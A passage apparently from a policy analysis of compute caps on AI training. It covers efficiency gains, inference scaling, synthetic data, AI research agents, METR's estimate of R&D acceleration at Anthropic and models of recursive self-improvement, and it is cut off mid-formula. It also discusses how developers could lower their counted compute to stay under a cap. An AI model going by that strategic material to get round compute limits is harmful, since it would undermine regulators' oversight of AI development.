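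| Efficiency gain per year | Years to gain a factor of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 6.2 |
| 2.8 times | 4.4 |
| 6 times | 2.6 |
| 9 times | 2.1 |
| 50 times | 1.2 |

A regulator could lower the cap to compensate, as Aguirre's plan provides. If training methods became 6 times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall from 10^26 to about 5×10^23 FLOP within three years to hold effective compute constant.

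Recent progress may be faster than these estimates. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of AI research at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports the study's main result, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. The figure measures total progress, so it doesn't show how fast models would improve if training runs stayed the same size.

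Better base models also don't account for all progress in efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the loss of successive base models on OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the newest models are below 0.8. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then fell quickly.

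If the chart is accurate, most of OpenAI's progress in those three years came from post-training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Much of the sixfold annual gain may therefore have come outside pretraining. Pachocki attributes the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. He does not separate the effects of research from those of larger runs, so it's unclear how much of the improvement a cap would have prevented.

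Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until they can better monitor what their models do. Such a limit would apply no matter how developers reached it, so they could not use experiments to get around it, as they can with a cap on FLOP. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus prefers it to a compute limit for this reason.

MIRI's objection to limits on ability is that a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. This objection is weaker against a limit on perplexity, because engineers can measure loss throughout a run and stop at the limit. But perplexity depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, which makes companies hard to compare. It also misses gains from post-training, which made up most of OpenAI's progress for three years.

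### Methods that need large runs

The argument that experiments can substitute for larger runs depends on the assumption that a better method helps runs of every size about equally. Ho and colleagues also assume this, because they had too little data to test it. Gundlach and colleagues tested it and attribute 88% of their extrapolated efficiency gains to two innovations whose benefit grows with scale.

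The earlier estimate of 2.8 times a year implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find where this gain came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer and reversed well-known improvements one at a time, such as the way it represents word order or the rule that updates its parameters, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss.

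Most of the changes made less than a twofold difference. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gives 21.7, but they overlapped, and the combined gain was only a factor of 7.9. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenisation and a design called mixture of experts brought the total to about 76, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

One explanation, suggested by comparing Transformers and LSTMs, is that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. By the fitted formulas, this advantage nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold. Improvements to the Transformer since 2017, however, save about the same fraction of compute at any size, since a Transformer without them had an α of 0.089 instead of 0.093.

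The other innovation was a better rule for dividing compute between a larger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the network and the text should grow at the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for how much compute the new rule saves. They give the result for 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. The other rows apply the formula to larger runs.

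| Size of run under the old rule (FLOP) | Factor saved by the new rule |
|---|---|
| 1.3×10^22 | 3.7 |
| 10^24 | about 18 |
| 10^26 | about 130 |
| 10^28 | about 1,100 |

The larger figures are only an illustration. Under the old rule, a 10^26 FLOP training run would use 34 trillion parameters and fewer than 500 billion tokens, and developers would surely have noticed the mistake before reaching that scale.

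At 2023 budgets, the switch to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new rule for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, which gives a combined factor of about 3,360. The 88% is a share of the logarithm of this combined factor, because the gains multiply.

### What this means for a cap

A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not undo these gains, since Large and Small already use Transformers and the Chinchilla rule. But it would reduce what they could gain from similar discoveries in future. An innovation like the Transformer would cut the compute needed by a factor 3.6 times as large in a run of 10^28 FLOP as in one of 10^26. For an innovation like the Chinchilla rule, the factor would be about nine times as large.

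A cap would also end the growth in efficiency that comes from applying old methods to ever larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues show that this growth can be misleading, using the example of mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If developers train these models with more compute every year, their efficiency relative to the LSTM appears to grow by 63% a year, but they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. A developer that could not increase the size of its runs would get no further improvement from this method after adopting it.

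The estimate of 6 times a year may therefore be too high if training runs are capped. Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

Small experiments may also fail to reveal the methods that matter most. If the formulas for Transformers and LSTMs hold for very small runs, the LSTM has the lower loss below about 10^13 FLOP, so a researcher who tested only at that scale would have rejected the Transformer. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan and colleagues' rule also resulted partly from small experiments.

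Suppose a new method is worse than existing ones below 10^25 FLOP and better above. Small, testing at 10^24 FLOP, would discard it, while Large could discover its value with a few full-sized trials. If the method became better only above 10^27 FLOP, neither firm could discover its value in a trial allowed under the cap. A cap may therefore slow research for everyone while increasing Large's lead in the research that remains useful. But it also removes the extra benefit Large would otherwise get from using the same method in a bigger run.

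### Objections to the study

All of this depends on extrapolating from very small models. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the 2023 compute budget was tens of thousands of times larger than that of any run. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two values of α by 25% in either direction, holding the results at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860, compared with the original estimate of 3,360. When they did not hold those results fixed, it ranged from 17 to more than 2 million. The two innovations accounted for most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that scale matters seems more secure than any of the totals.

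The LSTM may also have performed badly because nobody has worked out how to scale it. Researchers spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, and similar effort might have produced a better trend for LSTMs. Similarly, researchers long thought that SGD, an older method of updating parameters, was much worse than the now standard Adam for training Transformers, until a 2025 study nearly closed the gap with better settings.

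Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which is a more serious omission because better selection of training text may be one of the largest sources of progress. They cite a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, while a tenfold gain has been claimed for a newer dataset. Experiments under a cap could remain very productive if the benefit of better data does not depend on scale. But some theories predict that cleaner data also makes loss fall faster with compute, in which case a cap would limit these gains too.

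The study also ends in 2023, before reasoning models. By one estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, the shift to reasoning was worth ten times as much pretraining compute, though each answer costs more to produce. Another paper argues that the figure of 22,000 may be about ten times too high, in which case the reconstructed total of 3,360 would more than account for the corrected figure.

Finally, two innovations in eleven years are a small sample. One of them corrected a mistake in an earlier rule, and there may be no comparable mistake left to find. The results are good evidence that some methods need large runs to show their full value, but weak evidence about what share of future methods will need them.

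### Anthropic's delayed run

In 2026 Anthropic postponed a large training run while continuing smaller experiments. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic wanted to better protect its models' parameters and improve alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions). It would wait longer if it had not made enough progress by January.

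Smaller-scale research inside the company continued. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei, in the notes to his essay, expected this research to make up for some of the delay but by no means all of it. A rough calculation supports him. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, six weeks of research raises it by about 23%, so a run that began in January would match one that was 23% larger and began in November. The model would still arrive six weeks late.

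Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than 100 others. This probably slowed its experiments too, so it is hard to tell how much the delay of the large run alone set the company back.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders cannot check the delay, because both the original date and the new one come from Anthropic. The company had already told prospective investors in October that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. The post accepts that Anthropic probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

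The case is also only a partial test of a cap, because Anthropic could still apply what it learned from its experiments to a later run of any size. Under a cap, the experiments would have to make up for a larger run that the company was not allowed to do.

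## Using inference in place of larger training runs

A developer that has reached the cap can still improve its results by using more compute each time its finished model works on a problem. It can then train its next model on the best results, or use the current one for AI research. All of this is inference, so a limit on training compute affects it only if the law specifically counts inference.

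### Longer reasoning

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so writing 10,000 tokens of working before its answer takes far more compute than answering at once. The extra tokens let it try several approaches and correct mistakes. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, popularised this method. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces OpenAI's chart showing that o1's scores on a hard mathematics test rose with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question.

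In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI analysed how far inference can replace training. Citing their work, Ord estimates that using ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as using 3 to 10 times as much pretraining compute. The gains often level off once inference has grown by a few orders of magnitude.

At that rate, a model trained at the cap would need between 10 and 125 times its usual inference to match a model trained with ten times as much compute. To match the 10^28 FLOP run that Large could do without a cap, it would need between 100 and 16,000 times its usual inference. The gains from extra inference probably level off before the upper part of that range.

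But the bigger model would also take more compute to run. Under the Chinchilla rule, ten times the training compute gives a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 3.2 times as much compute. An answer from the capped model would then take 3 to 40 times as much compute as an equally good answer from the bigger one. That may be acceptable for an important research question, but not for a free chatbot.

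A developer can also choose which problems get the extra compute. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question, whereas a larger network uses more compute on every question. A cap would therefore hurt everyday products more than difficult, valuable work, which is the opposite of what it should do if its purpose is to prevent dangerous abilities.

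Newer models show large gains, but most measurements of them don't isolate the effect of inference. In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes was the same base model with added reasoning training and more time to think. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics test. The added training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and Epoch AI thinks spending the same compute on further pretraining would have made almost no difference. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from training and how much from longer thinking.

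*The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5×10^24 FLOP of training, or 3.5% of the cap on Large and Small. Since o1 also reasons at length, the example mainly shows that a good reasoning model doesn't need a very large training run. The poster also gives a more relevant example, in which smaller models using extended reasoning can beat models 14 times larger that run at standard settings.

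Small can also benefit from this. A compute-optimal network for a 10^26 FLOP training run has about 0.9 trillion parameters. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, or 1.8×10^12 FLOP. Inference usually gets lower utilisation than training, and at 10% utilisation an H100 would generate about 54 tokens a second. If every answer took 100,000 tokens, Small could produce about 470,000 answers a day with all its chips, and Large about 47 million. Either firm could give a single problem as much reasoning as is useful, but Large could do this for 100 times as many problems.

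Longer reasoning also makes models harder to regulate. If an inspector tests a model with a short reasoning limit and the developer later raises the limit, the test results no longer apply to the product. Caparelli Piochi proposes that developers declare the longest reasoning they will allow per call, and that evaluators test for dangerous abilities at that setting. This seems sensible, but a limit per call doesn't stop a user from making many calls.

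### Many attempts at one problem

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose Small can afford 100 attempts at each of its problems. With the same number of problems, Large can afford 10,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Small, 100 attempts | Large, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | almost 100% | almost 100% |
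| 1 in 100 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Large's extra chips determine whether it can solve some of the hard problems, but they don't help with the easy ones. The formula overstates the benefit of repeated attempts, because attempts by one model aren't really independent. If the model lacks an idea that the solution needs, p may be practically zero, and no number of attempts will help. A larger training run might have supplied the idea.

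The firm also has to recognise the successful attempt. Suppose a checking program accepts every correct answer, but also wrongly accepts a fraction f of the incorrect ones. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f).

If one attempt in 100 is correct and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, about half of the accepted answers are correct. If only one attempt in 10,000 is correct, the share falls to about 1%. Making more attempts would give the firm more accepted answers but wouldn't change the share that are correct.

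This is why Ord expects extra inference to help most where solutions can be checked objectively, as in some mathematics and programming. A proof in a formal language is close to the ideal case, because a program can check every step and f is practically zero. Software tests are less reliable, since a program can pass them and still be wrong. There may be no automatic check for a business strategy or a legal argument, in which case people have to read the attempts. Small could hire as many readers as Large, but neither could hire enough to read 10,000 attempts at every problem.

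### Generated training data

A developer can have a model attempt many problems, keep the attempts that pass a check, and train another model on them. The new model learns to do in one attempt what previously took many. According to reports that Ord cites, OpenAI may have trained its o3 model on data from many runs of o1.

The developer can then repeat the process with the new model on harder problems. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. In each round, extra inference raises the quality of a model's answers, and training builds that quality into the next model. He thinks it could speed up progress considerably while leaving policymakers less aware of what the best models can do.

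Under a cap, each new model would therefore have better training data than its predecessor. The size of the improvement would depend partly on how many attempts the developer had the compute to generate and discard.

Reinforcement learning repeats these steps continuously, and each adjusted model generates the next batch of attempts. Generating the attempts is inference and adjusting the parameters is training, but both happen within one job on the same chips.

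By a standard approximation, generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. The share of compute that goes into changing parameters therefore depends on how many attempts the developer discards:

| Attempts generated for each one used in training | Generation, FLOP per parameter | Training, FLOP per parameter | Share that changes parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 75% |
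| 10 | 20 | 6 | 23% |
| 100 | 200 | 6 | 3% |

Many reinforcement learning methods also learn from failed attempts, so they are close to the first row. A developer that keeps only rare successes on very hard problems would be nearer the last row.

Suppose a developer spends 7×10^25 FLOP on pretraining, which leaves 3×10^25 under the cap, and then generates attempts and trains on one in a hundred. If the law counts only the compute that changes parameters, the developer can spend all of the remaining 3×10^25 FLOP on this training, and generating the attempts takes another 10^27. That is 8% of Large's annual compute, but it would take Small eight years. If generation counts too, both firms have to fit generation and training into 3×10^25 FLOP. They can then generate only about one thirty-fourth as many attempts, and Large would lose its advantage at this stage for any one model.

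Existing rules differ on whether generating synthetic data counts as training compute. The EU AI Act counts it, as Epoch AI notes, while the 2023 US executive order did not. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the answer might depend on how a developer organises the work. Attempts generated inside a reinforcement learning job would plausibly count as part of the training run, but the same attempts generated a week earlier in a separate job probably wouldn't. This would be an odd distinction, and developers would certainly notice that they might lower their counted compute by generating attempts separately.

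Developers can also use substantial amounts of inference compute outside reinforcement learning. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pretraining compute budget, which Epoch AI describes as a relatively extreme case. Developers also use models to filter text, add worked steps to existing problems, and grade other models' answers. Kimi K2's developers used models to create practice environments with tools, tasks and grading rules. A developer may also generate millions of responses to train a reward model, a separate network that grades answers. A thorough rule would have to count the inference compute used for all these purposes.

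Text generated for customers is harder to regulate. Large's model would produce an enormous amount of it every day, and Large could later train on the best of it where its contracts allow. If the law exempted this text, the firm with the most customers would get the most training data that doesn't count toward the cap. Counting it would require inspectors to trace each piece back to the computation that produced it, long after the sale.

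It is also unclear how much these methods can improve a model. Reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 10% to 71%. According to Epoch AI, this took a fifth of the compute used to pretrain the base model. But xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pretraining, roughly 10^26 FLOP, and Ord sees no significant improvement from it. He calls this evidence inconclusive. One possible explanation is that the first improvements take little compute because the base model already has most of the necessary knowledge, and later ones take far more.

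### AI agents that do research

An agent is a model run by a program that gives it tools, such as a code editor or a web browser, and calls it repeatedly until the task is finished. One task can take hundreds of calls, and Caparelli Piochi notes that the total inference compute can far exceed the compute used to train the model. If Large ran agents on half of its chips all year at 10% utilisation, the agents would use about 1.6×10^27 FLOP, sixteen times the cap.

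Agents matter under a training cap because they can help find better training methods for the next capped run. They write the code for experiments, run them and analyse the results. Anthropic, using its own models as raters, estimates that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027, but a few months of self-rated data are a weak basis for that forecast.

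A share of the work is also a poor measure of speed. One available measure is the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa estimates what eight times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The simplest of his models is

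increase in output = M^β,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If β was one half, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.8 times the output. Other standard models, with different assumptions about how far code can substitute for other work, give between 2.3 and 2.9.

If the other half of the work were a strict bottleneck, even instant coding could only double a researcher's output, and there would be no use for more than twice the code. Unless much of the new code is worthless, people must have found ways to substitute code for other work, which is why the answer isn't lower.

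That exception is important because all of these figures are correct only if a line of code is worth as much as before. If half of the new code were padding, M would be 4 and the formula would give 2. If three-quarters were padding, it would give 1.4. Kwa presents the conclusions as his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

Survey estimates vary even more widely. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported that AI had raised the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times and its speed by 3 times. METR expects the reported speedup to overstate the increase in value. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Mythos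 5.

METR regarded those answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). The answers came from informal Slack polls that took little effort to answer, and speeding up an individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. METR's staff spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

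The report's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. As thezvi quotes the report, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The result varies considerably with the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

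METR offers two explanations for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make part of the apparent acceleration an error, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees said that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely works entirely alone. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

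These findings seem to contradict what Anthropic had published. According to Benzinga's (2026) description of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research. In its September report on the model Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi.

Part of the explanation is that METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while the August report compares the current pace with what it would be without AI. Suppose the pace of progress has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without AI, Anthropic would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI would be speeding it up by a factor of about 1.7. METR's central estimates are therefore compatible with Anthropic's claim that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

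METR also had newer data. The technical report on Haiku 5.5, another Anthropic model, had given an acceleration of 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

The rest seems to come from how Anthropic presented its estimate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public August report with the private version that METR read. The public version said "not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, so the public wording was technically correct but not very informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level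 of acceleration".

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted parts, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

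She may well be right, but the choice of baseline leaves some doubt. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy calls for the fastest sustained rate, and a faster baseline would make the ratio smaller. If the true earlier rate were 25% higher than METR's, for example, a factor of 1.9 would become 1.5.

Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI is speeding up research, but said it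 was hard to know by exactly how much.

The benchmarks are another weakness because they consist mainly of tasks with clear answers. Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts also work best on such tasks, so the index may exaggerate progress on other work. However, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's text, includes a caution that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

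### How many agents each firm could run

Suppose Large and Small have the same model, trained at the cap. At 54 tokens a second per H100, one chip can run one agent that writes continuously at about that speed. If each firm uses half its chips to run agents, Large can run 500,000 and Small 5,000. Large could also run fewer agents and have each reason for longer, or assign a hundred agents to the same problem and keep the best result.

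Aguirre's speed limit on inference would not prevent this. At 10% utilisation, all 500,000 agents together perform about 5×10^19 FLOP/s, half of what he would allow a single system. Other provisions might stop them, such as his ban on autonomous self-improvement or a waiting period before new models may do AI research.

People are a more immediate constraint, at least while agents mostly assist researchers. If one researcher can direct 50 agents, Large needs 10,000 researchers to keep all its agents busy and Small needs 100. With only 1,000 researchers, Large could use 50,000 agents, and its advantage over Small would fall from 100-fold to 10-fold. Agents that needed less direction would remove this constraint, although they might still have to wait for experimental results.

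## Whether total holdings decide who advances

The biggest AI developers differ much less in how many chips they have than Large and Small do. Epoch AI estimates how many chips five American developers were using at the end of 2025, and the highest estimate is less than three times the lowest.

| Developer | Chips in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
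| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals are so wide that Google DeepMind may well have had more chips than OpenAI. Large has about as many chips as Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that builds Meta's most advanced models, and Small has about a sixtieth as many as SpaceXAI. But holdings change quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had about ten times as many chips as Small, and its holdings grew roughly 17-fold in the next two years. The list leaves out Chinese developers because Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) starts with the American companies its researchers know best.

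These figures count chips that a developer uses, whoever owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent the rest from cloud companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, or roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But it rents much of that capacity to customers and uses some for jobs such as recommending videos, so Google DeepMind probably had less than half of it. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, Epoch AI estimates, up from 63% in early 2024.

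How many chips a company uses matters more for research than how many it owns, and a rental contract can change the number it uses within months. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now SpaceXAI). That capacity was about half of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

### Researchers and experiment compute

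Better training methods come from people with ideas and from the chips on which they test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with the equation

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of a firm's existing methods, K is its experiment compute and L is its research labour. F combines K and L into an amount of research effort, and θ only sets the scale. If φ is below 1, each percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. If λ is below 1, some of the effort is wasted on duplicate work.

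The form of F decides how much extra chips help:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so a researcher short of chips can make up for it by choosing experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, they are complements, so people without chips are held back because they cannot test their ideas.

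Suppose Large and Small have the same researchers and Large has 100 times the experiment compute. If the two inputs have equal weight and are in balance at Small, the formula gives:

| σ | Large's research effort relative to Small's |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| close to 0 | 1 |

If chips and researchers are strong complements, Large's extra chips are nearly useless until it hires more people. But strong complementarity would also make chips decisive if researchers were plentiful and chips were scarce.

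Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, firms should have responded by using much more compute per employee. They did, and Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58.

But the largest models also grew enormously over the same years. A firm that wants to test ideas at close to full size needs more compute for each test as its models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of full-sized experiments a firm can afford:

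number of experiments = x × experiment compute / compute of the largest training run,

where x allows for the benefit of extrapolating from smaller trials. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to pay, and σ came out at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

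Neither number is very reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year. Headcounts included sales and operations staff, and some of the pay data came from job advertisements. The worst problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's later estimate for the same company and year implies that experiments and other preparation took about nine times as much compute as final runs. A fixed ratio also means that the number of full-sized experiments never changes, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, even though the second version is supposed to measure that number's effect.

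The second version implies that a cap gives Large an advantage in experiments that it did not have before, if research needs experiments as big as the final run. Suppose both firms use half their compute for research and a tenth of that half on one final run. Without a cap, each has enough compute for nine experiments as big as its own final run, however many chips it has. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, Large's final run shrinks and its experiment budget is enough for 56 experiments of that size, while Small, whose final run is below the cap, still has nine.

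### When chips also supply the labour

A firm can now use chips for research labour too, by running AI agents. Whitfill and Wu write this as

L = H + A × K_inf / c,

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the compute spent on running agents and c is the compute needed for one agent that can replace a researcher. A appears because better methods let the same chips run more agents.

Once agents greatly outnumber people, H hardly matters. Large can then have 100 times as much of both inputs, which gives it 100 times the research effort whatever σ is. The dispute over substitution is therefore important for whether progress can speed up on a fixed stock of chips, but matters much less for the comparison between Large and Small. Duplicated work still reduces Large's advantage. If λ is 0.5, for example, 100 times the effort produces 10 times the speed.

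Agents cannot yet replace researchers at everything. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can always stand in for one strong one. By that logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He instead divides research into many tasks that are complements, of which AI can do a share a. With agents equivalent to X researchers and L human ones, research effort is

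(a^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)),

until a reaches X/(L+X). Beyond that point people help with the automated tasks as well, and research effort is simply L + X. He uses a σ of 0.61, which here measures how easily output on one task makes up for another.

Suppose both firms have 1,000 researchers and use half their chips for agents, so that Small runs 5,000 and Large 500,000. If each agent is as productive as a person on the tasks it can do, the formula gives these results, as multiples of what 1,000 people could do alone:

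| Share of tasks AI can do | Small | Large | Large's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.7 | 5.7 | 1.6 times |
| 75% | 5.8 | 30 | 5 times |
| 90% | 6.0 | 160 | 27 times |
| 99% | 6.0 | 490 | 82 times |

When AI can do 50% of the work, Large has far more agents than it can use, because people have to do the other half. Chips become decisive only when AI can do nearly all of it. A cap might delay that point by slowing the growth of the models' abilities, which would help Small. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experiment compute, and 500,000 agents would presumably soon run short of chips for their experiments.

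### Whether a lead can feed on itself

If better models speed up research enough, a small lead in chips might turn into a large and growing lead in ability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without any more chips or people. They multiply three numbers:

- the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
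- the proportional rise in research effort when models improve by one point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index
- the number of points gained when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is about 6.5

The product must exceed 1, so each point on the index has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure, using Anthropic as the example. Its models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That comes to about 9% a point, and they think the engineers probably overstated the gain.

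However, this is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing. If the last doubling in productivity came with the last four points, the recent figure would be about 17%, over the threshold.

Tadepalli is less sceptical. In his model, acceleration requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough and the chips to support more automated research fast enough. The measured strength of each effect must exceed 1. His central estimates are 3.45 for new tasks (interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, which seems a fair reflection of how uncertain the question is. They hold in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

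More data may not settle this question soon. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers and policy experts could not agree on whether automation would make AI progress accelerate or level off. Their assumptions about how research works differed so much that the same new evidence could fit both views.

A cap could also cut the feedback off. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which

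capability = min(A, T) × T,

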